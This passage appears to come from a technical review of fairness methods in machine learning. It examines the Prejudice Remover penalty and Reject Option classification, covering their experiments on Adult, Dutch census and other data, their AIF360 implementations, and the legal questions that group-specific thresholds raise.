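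The middle term is the fairness penalty, in which R is the prejudice index multiplied by the number of records to put it on the same scale as the loss. Calculating R requires P(y | s), the probability that a random member of group s receives prediction y. An exact calculation would sum over every possible combination of features, weighting each by how common it is in the group, which is impractical with more than a few features. Kamishima and colleagues replaced this sum with the average score of the group's members in the training data.

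The 2011 version used a different shortcut, averaging each group's features and then scoring this average person. This approximated the group's average score poorly because scores don't rise in a straight line with log-odds. For example, two people with log-odds of 0 and 6 have scores of 0.50 and 0.998, which average 0.75, but a person with the average log-odds of 3 has a score of 0.95.

The table below applies the objective to the ten applicants. It leaves out the L2 term and uses a simple model that gives everyone in a group the same score.

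| Score for men / women | Loss | Penalty R | Total at η = 1 | Total at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.4 | 5.87 | 0.86 | 6.73 | 10.18 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 | 6.10 | 0.21 | 6.31 | 7.15 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 6.73 | 0 | 6.73 | 6.73 |

Without a penalty, the first row is best because its scores match the employer's decisions. The compromise in the second row has the lowest total at η = 1, and equal scores have the lowest total at η = 5.

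A model can also reduce the penalty by lowering both groups' scores. If the average scores fell to 0.08 for men and 0.04 for women, R would drop from 0.86 to 0.04, although men would still be twice as likely as women to get a favourable outcome. Where favourable labels are rare, lowering almost everyone's score reduces accuracy relatively little, so a strong penalty may produce a model that predicts an unfavourable outcome for nearly everyone.

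### The Adult experiment

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 records from the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and five-fold cross-validation. They set λ to 1 throughout.

| Method | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.851 | 0.189 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.850 | 0.184 |
| Prejudice Remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 |
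| Prejudice Remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 |
| Prejudice Remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.822 | 0.332 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 0.826 | 0.267 |
| Two naive Bayes | 0.813 | −0.002 |

At η = 5, the penalty removed about a quarter of the disparity and lowered accuracy by less than one point, a far better result than deleting the sex column. Larger reductions in disparity lowered accuracy much more. Predicting a low income for everyone gives 76% accuracy with no disparity, and logistic regression was only about nine points more accurate than that. The penalty eliminated more than half of this advantage at η = 15 and almost all of it at η = 30.

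The model at η = 30 was also less fair than its disparity of 0.010 suggests. Kamishima and colleagues report that its prejudice index, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was still 0.017, about a third of the value for plain logistic regression. Together, the two figures are consistent with a model that predicts a high income for about 1% of men and almost no women.

The last row of the table is two naive Bayes, a rival method by Calders and Verwer. It trains one naive Bayes classifier for each group, then adjusts the groups' base rates inside the model in small steps until the predicted labels show no gap between the groups. It removed the whole disparity and was still more accurate than Prejudice Remover at η = 15. Kamishima and colleagues concede that their method removes prejudice less efficiently. They measured efficiency by dividing the information that predictions carry about sex by the information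 they carry about the true label, so lower is better. The ratio was 0.21 for logistic regression, 0.16 for Prejudice Remover at η = 15, 0.39 for Prejudice Remover at η = 30, and 0.00002 for two naive Bayes.

### A test with two features

Kamishima and colleagues defend their method by arguing that it distinguishes between features, while two naive Bayes treats them all alike. They illustrated this with 20,000 artificial records in two groups of about equal size. Each person has a random number ε, centred on zero. The first feature is ε, and the second is ε + 1 in the advantaged group and ε − 1 in the other. The label is favourable if the two features add up to zero or more, so members of the advantaged group need an ε of at least −0.5 and members of the other group need at least 0.5. About 69% of the advantaged group and 31% of the other group qualify.

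Without a penalty, the model gave both features a weight of about 11. At η = 150, the weights in the disadvantaged group were 55.3 for the first feature and −53.0 for the second, and the weights in the other group were similar. Kamishima and colleagues point out that the second weight is smaller in absolute value, and conclude that the method pushes the model toward ignoring features that depend on the group.

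A weight of −53 is hardly a sign that the model ignores a feature, though. With the constants included, the log-odds are

- disadvantaged group: 55.3ε − 53.0(ε − 1) − 53.6 = 2.3ε − 0.6
- advantaged group: 56.1ε − 54.1(ε + 1) + 53.6 = 2.0ε − 0.5

The large weights nearly cancel, and so do the parts that differ between the groups. Members of both groups now need an ε of about 0.25 for a favourable prediction, and about 40% of each group get one. The penalty has moved the model away from the group-dependent part of the second feature, although the feature still has a large weight. The experiment also cannot show a preference for the first feature, because the two features differ only by a constant within each group. Each group has its own constant term, so the model could have reached the same decisions with the second feature alone.

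The model applies the same cut-off to both groups, but the recorded labels were based on a different cut-off for each, so by this arithmetic the model mispredicts about 19% of them.

The general argument is sounder than the paper's credit example. A model can lose less accuracy as the disparity falls if some useful features are independent of the group, because it can rely on those. If every useful feature depends on the group, the model has to give up some of the information it uses to predict. In the credit example, the two naive Bayes method raises the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group alike, while Prejudice Remover can favour the members who are most able to repay. But if all members are about equally able to repay, Prejudice Remover can't reduce the disparity without losing accuracy.

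### Limits of the 2012 method

Ordinary logistic regression with an L2 term has a single best solution, and a good algorithm finds it from any starting point. The fairness penalty isn't convex, so the combined objective can have several local minima (solutions that no small change improves). Kamishima and colleagues start from an ordinary logistic regression for each group and improve it step by step, but they acknowledge that the search sometimes gets stuck in one. On the artificial data, results became unstable above η = 200.

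Because each group has separate weights, the model needs a person's group as an input when it makes a prediction, which can be a legal problem. Each set of weights is also trained on less data. In the Adult dataset, high-earning women are rare, so the women's weights depend on roughly 600 high earners.

The method also assumes that the protected attribute has only a few values. Each value needs its own weights and its own average score, so an attribute with many categories leaves few records for each. A continuous attribute, such as exact age, must first be grouped into ranges.

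### Equal scores and equal decisions

Five years later, the same researchers revisited why two naive Bayes had done so much better. Part of the reason is that the penalty compares average scores rather than the decisions people receive. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, so the penalty is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts everyone in the first group and only half of the second.

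Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, call the first condition model-based independence. It would guarantee equal treatment if the classifier drew each decision at random, accepting 60% of people with a score of 0.6. Actual independence means that the final decisions, after the threshold, are independent of the group. Two naive Bayes is designed to achieve this directly, by adjusting the model until the predicted labels match.

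The paper's second reason why the two conditions differ is that a model may describe the population wrongly. This matters for naive Bayes, which makes simplifying assumptions about how features are distributed. Prejudice Remover avoids the problem by averaging over real records, so for logistic regression the two conditions differ because of the threshold.

Kamishima and colleagues then modified the penalty to count decisions instead of averaging scores. A count changes in jumps, so the usual algorithms, which follow the slope of the objective, no longer work. The team instead used Powell's method, which does not need the slope. The next table compares the two versions on Adult and on the Dutch census, with sex as the protected attribute. "Gap" is the statistical parity difference.

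| | Adult: accuracy | Gap | Predicted + | Dutch: accuracy | Gap | Predicted + |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.862 | 0.172 | 18.5% | 0.819 | 0.171 | 42.2% |
| Original penalty, η = 30 | 0.814 | 0.056 | 5.0% | 0.790 | 0.161 | 32.0% |
| Modified penalty, η = 10,000 | 0.828 | 0.008 | 24.1% | 0.716 | 0.001 | 63.5% |
| Two naive Bayes | 0.825 | 0.000 | 23.4% | 0.757 | −0.003 | 47.4% |

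On Adult, the original penalty narrowed the gap largely by making favourable predictions rare. The model predicted a high income for only 5% of people, although 23.5% had one. Nearly all of those predictions were correct, but they covered just 21% of the high earners. On the Dutch data, the penalty lowered accuracy by three points and hardly changed the gap. Above η = 100, the model put everyone in the same class.

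The modified penalty almost eliminated both gaps, and on Adult it was more accurate than the original. On the Dutch data it lost ten points of accuracy and gave the favourable outcome to 63.5% of people, compared with 47.6% in the recorded labels. Two naive Bayes closed the gap there with a smaller loss of accuracy. Applying the penalty to decisions fixed the disparity, but good weights remained hard to find.

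To see how much unfair labels distort such accuracy figures, Kamishima and colleagues simulated people with 20 yes-or-no features. Eighteen features determined a fair label and the other two determined the group, while the recorded label depended on all 20. They trained only on recorded labels and repeated the test with 100 pairs of datasets. Logistic regression matched 98.4% of the recorded labels and 89.4% of the fair ones. With the original penalty, it matched 92.8% and 92.0%. Accuracy on the recorded labels therefore fell partly because the model reproduced less of their bias. The simulation favours the penalty because its fair labels are independent of the group by design.

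### The penalty in neural networks

The penalty is computed from only scores and group membership, so it can be added to any classifier that produces probabilities. Neural networks usually use one set of parameters for all groups. *FFB*, a benchmark of in-processing methods (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), gives its networks only the non-sensitive features, so these models need the protected attribute during training but not afterwards.

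Their version gave users reasonable control on tables and images, where a larger η generally meant a smaller disparity. When the network classified online comments as toxic or not, changing the strength of the penalties had no effect on the statistical parity difference. Disparity also varied much more than accuracy between training runs, for this penalty and most of the others they tested. One reason may be that networks learn from small batches of records. Han and colleagues used batches of 32 for COMPAS, which contain about six women on average, so an average over the women in a batch is a noisy estimate for the whole group.

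The best trade-off in the benchmark came from a different penalty, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which measures dependence by comparing the similarities between pairs of records. It did particularly well on tabular data and less well on images.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compared their own penalty with the neural version of Prejudice Remover as a baseline. The table gives their averages over ten runs, in percentage points, for the same network without and with the mutual-information penalty. "ACS income" is a newer census dataset with the same task as Adult.

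| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.6 → 81.8 | 16.5 → 0.7 | 8.4 → 12.5 |
| Adult, race | 84.4 → 82.1 | 13.5 → 1.5 | 9.3 → 0.9 |
| COMPAS, sex | 66.9 → 65.0 | 13.2 → 3.9 | 11.4 → 3.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.0 → 67.2 | 17.2 → 5.6 | 19.4 → 6.5 |
| ACS income, sex | 82.0 → 80.0 | 10.3 → 0.4 | 2.1 → 4.5 |
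| ACS income, race | 81.2 → 80.3 | 10.1 → 0.4 | 7.4 → 4.3 |

These results are much better than those of 2012. On Adult, the network almost eliminated the disparity between the sexes with an accuracy of 81.8%, while the logistic regression's accuracy had dropped to 76.9% when its disparity was that small. On both income datasets, however, the penalty widened the equal opportunity difference between men and women, probably because far fewer women than men have high recorded incomes. To select equal shares of both, the network probably has to pick high-earning women more readily than high-earning men, but Liu and colleagues report only the size of the gap, not its direction. Liu and colleagues' own penalty left a parity gap of 2.4 points on Adult, compared with 0.7 for Prejudice Remover, but it was more accurate (83.3%) and narrowed the equal opportunity difference to 2.3 points.

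*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) keeps the general form of the mutual information penalty but lets the user choose which quantity should be independent of the group, so the penalty can also address error rates. Choosing the prediction targets statistical parity, as in 2012. Choosing the prediction among people whose true label is favourable targets equal opportunity, and choosing whether the prediction is correct targets equal accuracy. When Monnier and colleagues penalised unequal accuracy on the Adult dataset, the statistical parity differences barely improved and some of the equal opportunity differences grew.

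The same formula works for any number of groups and outcomes, which eases one of the original method's limits. Monnier and colleagues divided the Adult records into eight groups by sex, race and family status, and a strong enough penalty brought the statistical parity difference between every pair of groups below 0.2. That limit is lenient, because Adult's overall gap between men and women is already about 0.19. In another test, a network sorted photographs of celebrities into three classes by hair colour. The strongest penalty cut the mutual information between its predictions and membership in four groups by 96%, with an accuracy loss of up to 9.1%.

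Small groups remain a problem because the penalty is estimated from each batch, so every batch must include enough people from every group. The equal opportunity version can use only people with favourable labels, about a quarter of the Adult records, and it worked less well for the non-white groups.

Monnier and colleagues compared their method with only one other, a penalty based on smoothed estimates of each group's score distribution. With 20 groups defined by sex and race, they added up every group's deviation from the overall rate of favourable predictions. Their strongest setting reduced this total from 1.10 to 0.19, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.8%. The other method reduced it to 0.02, but its accuracy was 76.0%, no better than predicting a low income for everyone.

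### The version in AIF360

AIF360, the toolkit that Bellamy and colleagues released in 2018, contains the logistic regression of 2012 without these later changes. According to the toolkit's source code, its `PrejudiceRemover` class wraps the original researchers' script, which the fairness-comparison project had already modified. The class writes the training data to a temporary text file, runs the script as a separate program and reads back the predicted labels and scores.

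The script handles one protected attribute at a time, and AIF360 reduces it to two values, advantaged or not. If a dataset lists both sex and race as protected, the class uses the first unless the user names another, and it drops the remaining one from the features. A model that keeps both columns therefore differs from this one in more than the penalty. The class also passes the group column to the script at prediction time, because each group has its own weights. Users should fill in missing values beforehand, because the script replaces them with column averages.

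Users can set η but not λ. AIF360's current documentation and source code both give η a default of 1.0. The smallest value in the 2012 results table was 5, which still left three-quarters of the disparity on Adult, so without tuning, Prejudice Remover is probably close to plain logistic regression and a weak baseline.

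## Reject Option classification: reversing uncertain decisions, from 2012 to now

Reject Option classification changes some of a trained classifier's decisions without changing the classifier. It acts only in the critical region, a band of uncertain scores around the decision threshold, where it gives members of the disadvantaged group the favourable outcome and members of the advantaged group the unfavourable one. Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang proposed it in a 2012 conference paper, *Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification*. The method needs only each person's score and group, so an employer can apply it to a model bought from a vendor.

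### Why borderline cases

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang hypothesized that discriminatory decisions cluster near the decision boundary. A prejudiced employer may still hire an outstanding woman and turn down a hopeless man, so prejudice matters most in borderline cases. Massaging and preferential sampling are based on the same idea.

*Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018), the journal extension of the 2012 paper, turned the hypothesis into a small model. An employer scores each applicant on merit, then subtracts a fixed bias from the scores of one group and adds it to the scores of the other. If the bias is 0.1 and the employer accepts everyone who ends up at 0.5 or above, a woman with a merit score of 0.55 drops to 0.45 and is rejected, while a man with 0.45 rises to 0.55 and is accepted. A woman with 0.8 drops to 0.7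 and is still accepted.

In this model, every wrong decision involves an adjusted score between 0.4 and 0.6. Anyone with access to the adjusted scores could undo all the wrong decisions by accepting women who score at least 0.4 and men who score at least 0.6. Reject Option classification does almost the same thing, using the classifier's scores instead of the employer's.

The hypothesis has some support from psychology. In hiring experiments in 1988–89 and 1998–99, white participants treated Black and white candidates alike when their qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, but discriminated against Black candidates when the right decision was ambiguous. Evidence on sex is less consistent. In another experiment, white participants preferred an average male applicant to an average female one, but a second experiment did not reproduce the result.

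The larger difficulty is that a classifier's uncertainty differs from an employer's. If the employer's adjusted scores settled every decision and the classifier could reconstruct them, the classifier would give every applicant a probability near 0 or 1. Its probabilities fall near 0.5 for other reasons. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes cases where the label is ambiguous from cases where the training data contain few or no similar examples. Neither is evidence of prejudice. Conversely, if a bank refused minority applicants without assessing them, a classifier trained on its decisions would refuse them with confidence, and they would fall outside the critical region.

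Researchers have nonetheless kept the hypothesis as a working assumption. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the critical region as the place where "fairness violations are more likely to occur".

The closest thing to a test is an experiment in the 2018 article. Kamiran and colleagues trained classifiers on the Dutch census of 1971, where the gap between men and women in the recorded label, economic status, was 58.66 points. They then tested the classifiers on the 2001 census, where the gap was less than half as large (the article gives both 28.23 and 24.23 points). Reversing more decisions usually lowers accuracy, but here it raised accuracy until the disparity had fallen to about 20 points. Many of the original decisions that were reversed were therefore wrong according to the 2001 labels.

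This fits the hypothesis, but also other explanations. The economic position of Dutch women changed greatly in those thirty years, so almost any method that moved the two groups' rates closer together might have gained accuracy. Showing that bias lies near the boundary would also have required reversing an equal number of decisions elsewhere and getting worse results.

### One rule and two thresholds

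The method has one setting, θ, between 0.5 and 1. If p is a person's score, the probability of the more likely label is the larger of p and 1 − p. If that probability is above θ, the method keeps the ordinary decision. If it is θ or less, the person is in the critical region and group membership decides the outcome. At θ = 0.6, the critical region covers scores from 0.4 to 0.6.

Suppose women are the disadvantaged group. A woman who scores below 1 − θ is outside the region and gets the unfavourable outcome. From 1 − θ to θ she gets the favourable outcome because of her group, and above θ she gets it because of her score. A man gets it only above θ. The rule is therefore the same as giving each group its own threshold:

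- disadvantaged group: + if p ≥ 1 − θ
- advantaged group: + if p > θ

The following table applies the rule to four women with scores of 0.35, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.80, and four men with scores of 0.30, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.70.

| θ | Threshold for women | Women accepted | Threshold for men | Men accepted | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58, 0.80 (50%) | 0.50 | 0.52, 0.57, 0.70 (75%) | 25 points |
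| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.58, 0.80 (50%) | 0.55 | 0.57, 0.70 (50%) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.44, 0.58, 0.80 (75%) | 0.60 | 0.70 (25%) | −50 points |

Ordinary decisions favour men by 25 points. At θ = 0.55, the rule reverses only the decision for the man with 0.52, and the acceptance rates match. At θ = 0.6, it also reverses the decisions for the woman with 0.44 and the man with 0.57, and the result favours women by 50 points. Larger datasets allow finer control, but the rule does not automatically stop at parity. As θ approaches 1, it accepts nearly all women and refuses nearly all men. Someone has to choose θ by checking the results on data with known groups.

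If the scores are accurate, the man with a score of 0.52 has a 52% chance of deserving the favourable label, so refusing him lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. In general, reversing a decision at score p lowers that number by |2p − 1|. The ordinary decisions are correct for an average of 5.08 of the eight people, compared with 5.04 at θ = 0.55 and 4.78 at θ = 0.6.

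This gives a reason to work near the boundary that doesn't depend on where prejudice occurs. The classifier is most likely to be wrong about borderline decisions, so reversing them lowers expected accuracy the least. Kamiran and colleagues likewise argue that even if every label in the critical region turned out wrong, the expected loss would grow less than if the same number of errors fell anywhere else.

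### The price of each error

They also describe the rule in terms of a loss matrix, a table that assigns a loss to each kind of error. A classifier that aims for accuracy assigns the same loss to refusing someone who deserves the favourable label as to accepting someone who does not. Reject Option classification multiplies the loss for a wrong refusal by θ/(1 − θ) in the disadvantaged group, and the loss for a wrong acceptance by the same factor in the advantaged group.

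At θ = 0.6, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Accepting a woman with a score of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, because there is a 60% chance that this is an error. Refusing her has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The two are equal, so 0.4 is the break-even point for women. For men, the weight of 1.5 applies to wrongly accepting instead of wrongly refusing, which puts their break-even point at 0.6.

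The ratio makes θ easier to judge. An employer may find it hard to say whether 0.6 is reasonable, but can discuss whether turning away a suitable woman is one and a half times as bad as hiring an unsuitable one. The ratio rises quickly with θ, to 3 at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95.

### Nobody is rejected

The method's name is misleading because in ordinary machine learning, a classifier with a reject option can decline to give a label. *Classification with Reject Option* describes the usual form, in which the classifier withholds its prediction if the probability of the most likely label is too low. For example, a medical system might handle easy cases itself and pass difficult ones to a doctor.

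Kamiran, Karim and Zhang borrowed the test for uncertainty but replaced the referral with a label that depends on the person's group. Everyone still gets an automatic decision, and no human reviews the uncertain cases. The textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* draws the same contrast. The method rejects the classifier's original label. The 2018 article renamed the rule "Probabilistic Rejection", but the earlier name was already established. Its abbreviation, ROC, is also confusing because statisticians use the same letters for the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots true positive rates against false positive rates.

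*Classification with Abstention but Without Disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) also combines fairness with abstention, but its classifier can really decline to decide. Its post-processing method has three possible outputs: favourable, unfavourable and no decision. The user sets the share of each group that the classifier must decide on, perhaps according to how many human experts are available. Among the people who get an automatic decision, the rate of favourable outcomes must be the same in every group.

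Schreuder and Chzhen found that a classifier that abstained at a moderate rate could meet the parity condition and still match the accuracy of an unconstrained one. That accuracy covers only the cases the classifier decided, and they warn that the method assumes human experts will treat the remaining people accurately and fairly. Reject Option classification makes no such assumption, but it gives up the extra information a human reviewer could collect. Researchers who report "reject option" results should therefore state which of the two methods they used.

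### The experiments of 2012 and 2018

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang tested the method in 2012 on Adult and on Communities and Crime, a dataset about violent crime in American communities with race as the protected attribute. They raised θ from 0.5 to 0.95 and plotted accuracy against disparity. Disparity fell to nearly zero at a θ of about 0.9, and accuracy was higher than with earlier methods at the same disparity. Users can choose any point on the curve without retraining the classifier, whereas Prejudice Remover requires retraining for each point and Reweighing offers no such curve.

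A θ of 0.9, however, is hard to reconcile with the original hypothesis that bias affects only close calls. The critical region then covers every score from 0.1 to 0.9, and the method gives the unfavorable label to a man whose predicted chance of a high income is 89%. Few people would call that case uncertain. If the hypothesis were right, a much narrower band should have been enough to remove the bias, so at this setting the method is reversing many decisions only to achieve parity.

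The 2012 paper also included a version for ensembles, groups of classifiers that vote. It treats disagreement as uncertainty, so it works even with classifiers that give no probabilities. In the strictest form, a person falls in the critical region if the classifiers disagree at all. The 2018 article shows that the choice of classifiers then determines who falls in the region, as θ does for a single classifier. On Communities and Crime, naive Bayes and a seven-neighbour classifier disagreed on about 37% of the records, and relabelling those was enough to remove the disparity.

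The 2018 article added the Dutch censuses and compared the best results of each approach at a disparity of 5 points.

| Dataset and attribute | Disparity in the labels | Best accuracy, earlier methods | Best accuracy, Reject Option variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, race | 43.1 points | 67% | 77% |
| Dutch census of 2001, sex | 29.9 points | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| Adult, sex | 19.5 points | 84.5% | 84.8% |

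The new method's lead is large on Communities and Crime, which has only 1,994 records, and very small on Adult. Kamiran and colleagues selected the highest accuracy among several variants and classifiers, and the best of many attempts benefits from luck. On Adult, for example, the strongest variant combined logistic regression with a decision tree. The new method also uses each person's group at the moment of decision, which massaging and Reweighing do not.

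This comparison included the methods from Kamiran and Calders's article but not Prejudice Remover. In its own 2012 test on the same number of Adult records, Prejudice Remover reached 80.1% at a 5-point disparity. That is well below 84.8%, though the two experiments split the data differently and Prejudice Remover used only logistic regression.

A third variant, Situational Rejection, adds a check modelled on situation testing, a legal procedure in which two similar applicants from different groups apply for the same thing. When a woman falls in the critical region, the method finds the men most similar to her and gives her the outcome that most of them received. Its trade-off curves were about as good as those of the basic rule, but on the Dutch data it took 78 seconds, compared with 8 for the basic rule. Kamiran and colleagues recommend it because the comparison with similar men could serve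 as evidence in court.

They also claim that the method removes unjustified disparity before justified disparity. Suppose a medical school admits 20% of applicants of each sex and a computing school admits 60%. If three-quarters of the women apply to medicine and three-quarters of the men to computing, the university admits 30% of women and 50% of men. The choice of school explains the whole 20-point gap. Following earlier work by Žliobaitė and colleagues, the 2018 article subtracts the explained part from the total gap and calls the remainder illegal discrimination, which is zero in this example.

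On Adult and the Dutch census, the method reduced this remainder to almost zero for every explanatory feature that Kamiran and colleagues consider reasonable, such as age or working hours. But they overstate the result when they conclude that the method prevents both overall and illegal discrimination. In the university example, the overall gap can be zero only if both schools admit the same share of applicants or at least one of them favours women over equally placed men. As long as part of a gap has an explanation, a user has to choose whether to bring the overall gap or the unexplained remainder to zero.

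Because the rule is applied after training, a user can change the protected attribute without retraining the classifier. Kamiran and colleagues did this on the Adult dataset with sex, race and education, and in each case disparity fell towards zero as θ rose. Massaging requires preparing the data and training the classifier again for each attribute.

### The search in AIF360

Most researchers who use the method today run the version in AIF360. The 2012 rule always centres the critical region on 0.5, whereas AIF360 searches for the best combination of centre and width.

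In version 0.2.3, the search tries 100 centres between 0.01 and 0.99. For each centre t, it tries 50 margins m, from zero to the distance between t and the nearer end of the scale. Each pair sets the threshold at t − m for the disadvantaged group and t + m for the advantaged group. The 2012 rule corresponds to t = 0.5 and m = θ − 0.5.

The user supplies validation data with true labels and picks one of three measures: the statistical parity difference, the equal opportunity difference or the average odds difference. The software calculates that measure for all 5,000 pairs, keeps the pairs whose value is between −0.05 and 0.05, and selects the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

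The movable centre makes the method more flexible. With the eight applicants from the earlier example, t = 0.45 and m = 0.04 give thresholds of 0.41 for women and 0.49 for men, so three applicants of each sex succeed. The 2012 rule can reach parity only by refusing the man with a score of 0.52, while these thresholds reach it by accepting the woman with 0.44. The disadvantaged group's threshold still cannot be higher than the other group's.

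Balanced accuracy also changes the results because it gives the true positive rate and the true negative rate equal weight, however rare the favourable label is. With accurate scores and no fairness condition, the threshold that maximises it equals the overall base rate, which is about 0.24 on Adult. AIF360 will therefore tend to choose a centre well below 0.5 on Adult and predict a high income for many more people than the unmitigated model does. This alone may lower plain accuracy, but a table that reports plain accuracy for both models makes the whole loss look like an effect of fairness.

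Users can change the default limit of 0.05. The search maximises balanced accuracy within the permitted range, so it often stops close to the edge of that range, and a remaining disparity of 4 or 5 points may not be the lowest the method can reach. The limit also doesn't hold exactly for new people, because the search checks it only on the validation data.

The code also chooses the wrong pair when none meets the limit. It prints a warning and takes the pair with the lowest value of the measure, when it should take the one with the value closest to zero. Because AIF360 reverses the usual sign, the lowest value is the worst for the disadvantaged group. With the default settings, this fallback should rarely occur for statistical parity, since a threshold of 0.99 usually refuses almost everyone in both groups and so meets the limit. It is more likely with a stricter limit or a narrower range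 of thresholds.

### Naming the disadvantaged group

The user has to specify which group is disadvantaged, and a wrong choice reverses the method's effect. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested the method on student records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students will complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact the others. McConvey and colleagues simulated a college that can see such a system's scores but can't change the model. They wrote their own version of Reject Option classification, set θ to 0.6 and treated the smallest group as disadvantaged.

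The system already predicted success for 91.6% of international students, the smaller group, and 75.6% of domestic students. Reject Option Classification raised the first figure to 92.1% and lowered the second to 71.3%, widening the gap from about 16 points to 21. When McConvey and colleagues treated the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged, instead of the smaller group, the gap shrank to 8.6 points.

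Gender caused another problem because the data had three categories and the method handles only two groups. The smallest category held 42 students whose gender was unknown or non-binary. The method treated women and men as one advantaged group, and the gap between them grew slightly, from 10.8 to 12.1 points.

Even when the method favours the right group, it may not help that group's members. A prediction of success counts as the favourable outcome here, but a struggling student who gets one never appears on an adviser's list. When the method favoured domestic students, the system missed 49.9% of the unsuccessful ones, up from 43.8%. Before using the method, an institution has to decide which outcome is good for the person who receives it.

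### Equal scores and unequal decisions

The main objection to Reject Option classification is that it treats people with the same score differently because of their group. At θ = 0.6, the woman with a score of 0.44 gets the job and the man with 0.57 does not. *Post-processing Algorithms* gives a starker example at θ = 0.7, where a noncitizen with a score of 0.32 succeeds and a citizen with 0.66 fails.

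Whether this is unfair depends on whether the scores are accurate. If the employer in the 2018 model has marked every woman down by 0.1 and every man up by 0.1, a woman at 0.44 has more merit than a man at 0.57, and separate thresholds correct an injustice. But if the scores are accurate, as with the bank whose repayment records correctly reflect some applicants' lack of family support, the rule lends to people who are less likely to repay and refuses others who are more likely to. No one can tell from the scores alone which situation applies.

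Kamiran's publications are inconsistent about using the protected attribute in decisions. Kamiran and Calders had preferred to keep it out of them. The 2018 article states that the law forbids the use of sensitive attributes in learning and prediction, so its classifiers are trained without them. It then explains that discrimination can be controlled only when each individual's group is known, and its relabelling rule uses that information.

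In the United States, the method is legally risky for employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court would have to decide whether a classifier counts as such a test, but the method's two thresholds are very close to what the statute describes.

Lenders face a similar difficulty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating against applicants by race, sex and other factors (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement*, 2026). A bank that set different thresholds for men and women would probably violate it. Until recently, banks also had to worry about disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without a legitimate business reason. This gave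 them a motive to narrow the gaps their models produced.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed that motive from its rules. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 eliminates disparate impact under the Act. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

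The new credit rule also limits special-purpose credit programs, which lenders had used to reach underserved groups. It prohibits or restricts programs that select customers by characteristics such as race or sex, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. These programs were probably the closest credit law came to permitting a group-specific threshold. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew their 2022 guidance encouraging such programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

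The rule may not last. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the regulator's reading of the Act. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court. Rouzer (2026) announced the case for one of the organisations representing them in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls it the second such suit. Even if the challengers win, the Act's ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex will remain.

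European Union law also distinguishes direct discrimination, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination through neutral rules. It leaves some room for positive action, but the Court of Justice has limited automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court ruled against a Bremen scheme that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it ruled against a Swedish scheme that could prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man. Both cases concerned public-sector jobs and neither involved an algorithm, but accepting a woman at 0.44 over a man at 0.57 resembles the Swedish scheme if the scores measure qualifications. The EU's data protection regulation also restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, so a firm may lack the information the method requires.

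### The reply about proxies

Defenders of separate thresholds reply that the alternatives also treat people differently by group, but less openly. Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova made this argument in 2018 about methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in prediction, which they called disparate learning processes. Reweighing is one of these if the classifier doesn't take the protected attribute as an input. So are the neural network versions of Prejudice Remover that need the attribute only in training. The original 2012 version, a logistic regression, is not, because it needs each person's group to make a prediction.

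A model that doesn't use sex as an input can still narrow a gap between men and women by changing how it treats features that correlate with sex. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) recounts a computer science example in which the model reaches parity by favouring people from sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people from male-dominated ones, such as machine learning.

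A correction intended for women then helps a man in human-computer interaction and harms a woman in machine learning. Group-specific thresholds avoid this, because they leave the order of candidates within each sex unchanged. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* also argues that if employers reward the fields that women already choose, women have less reason to enter the others, and the model may deepen the segregation that contributed to the gap.

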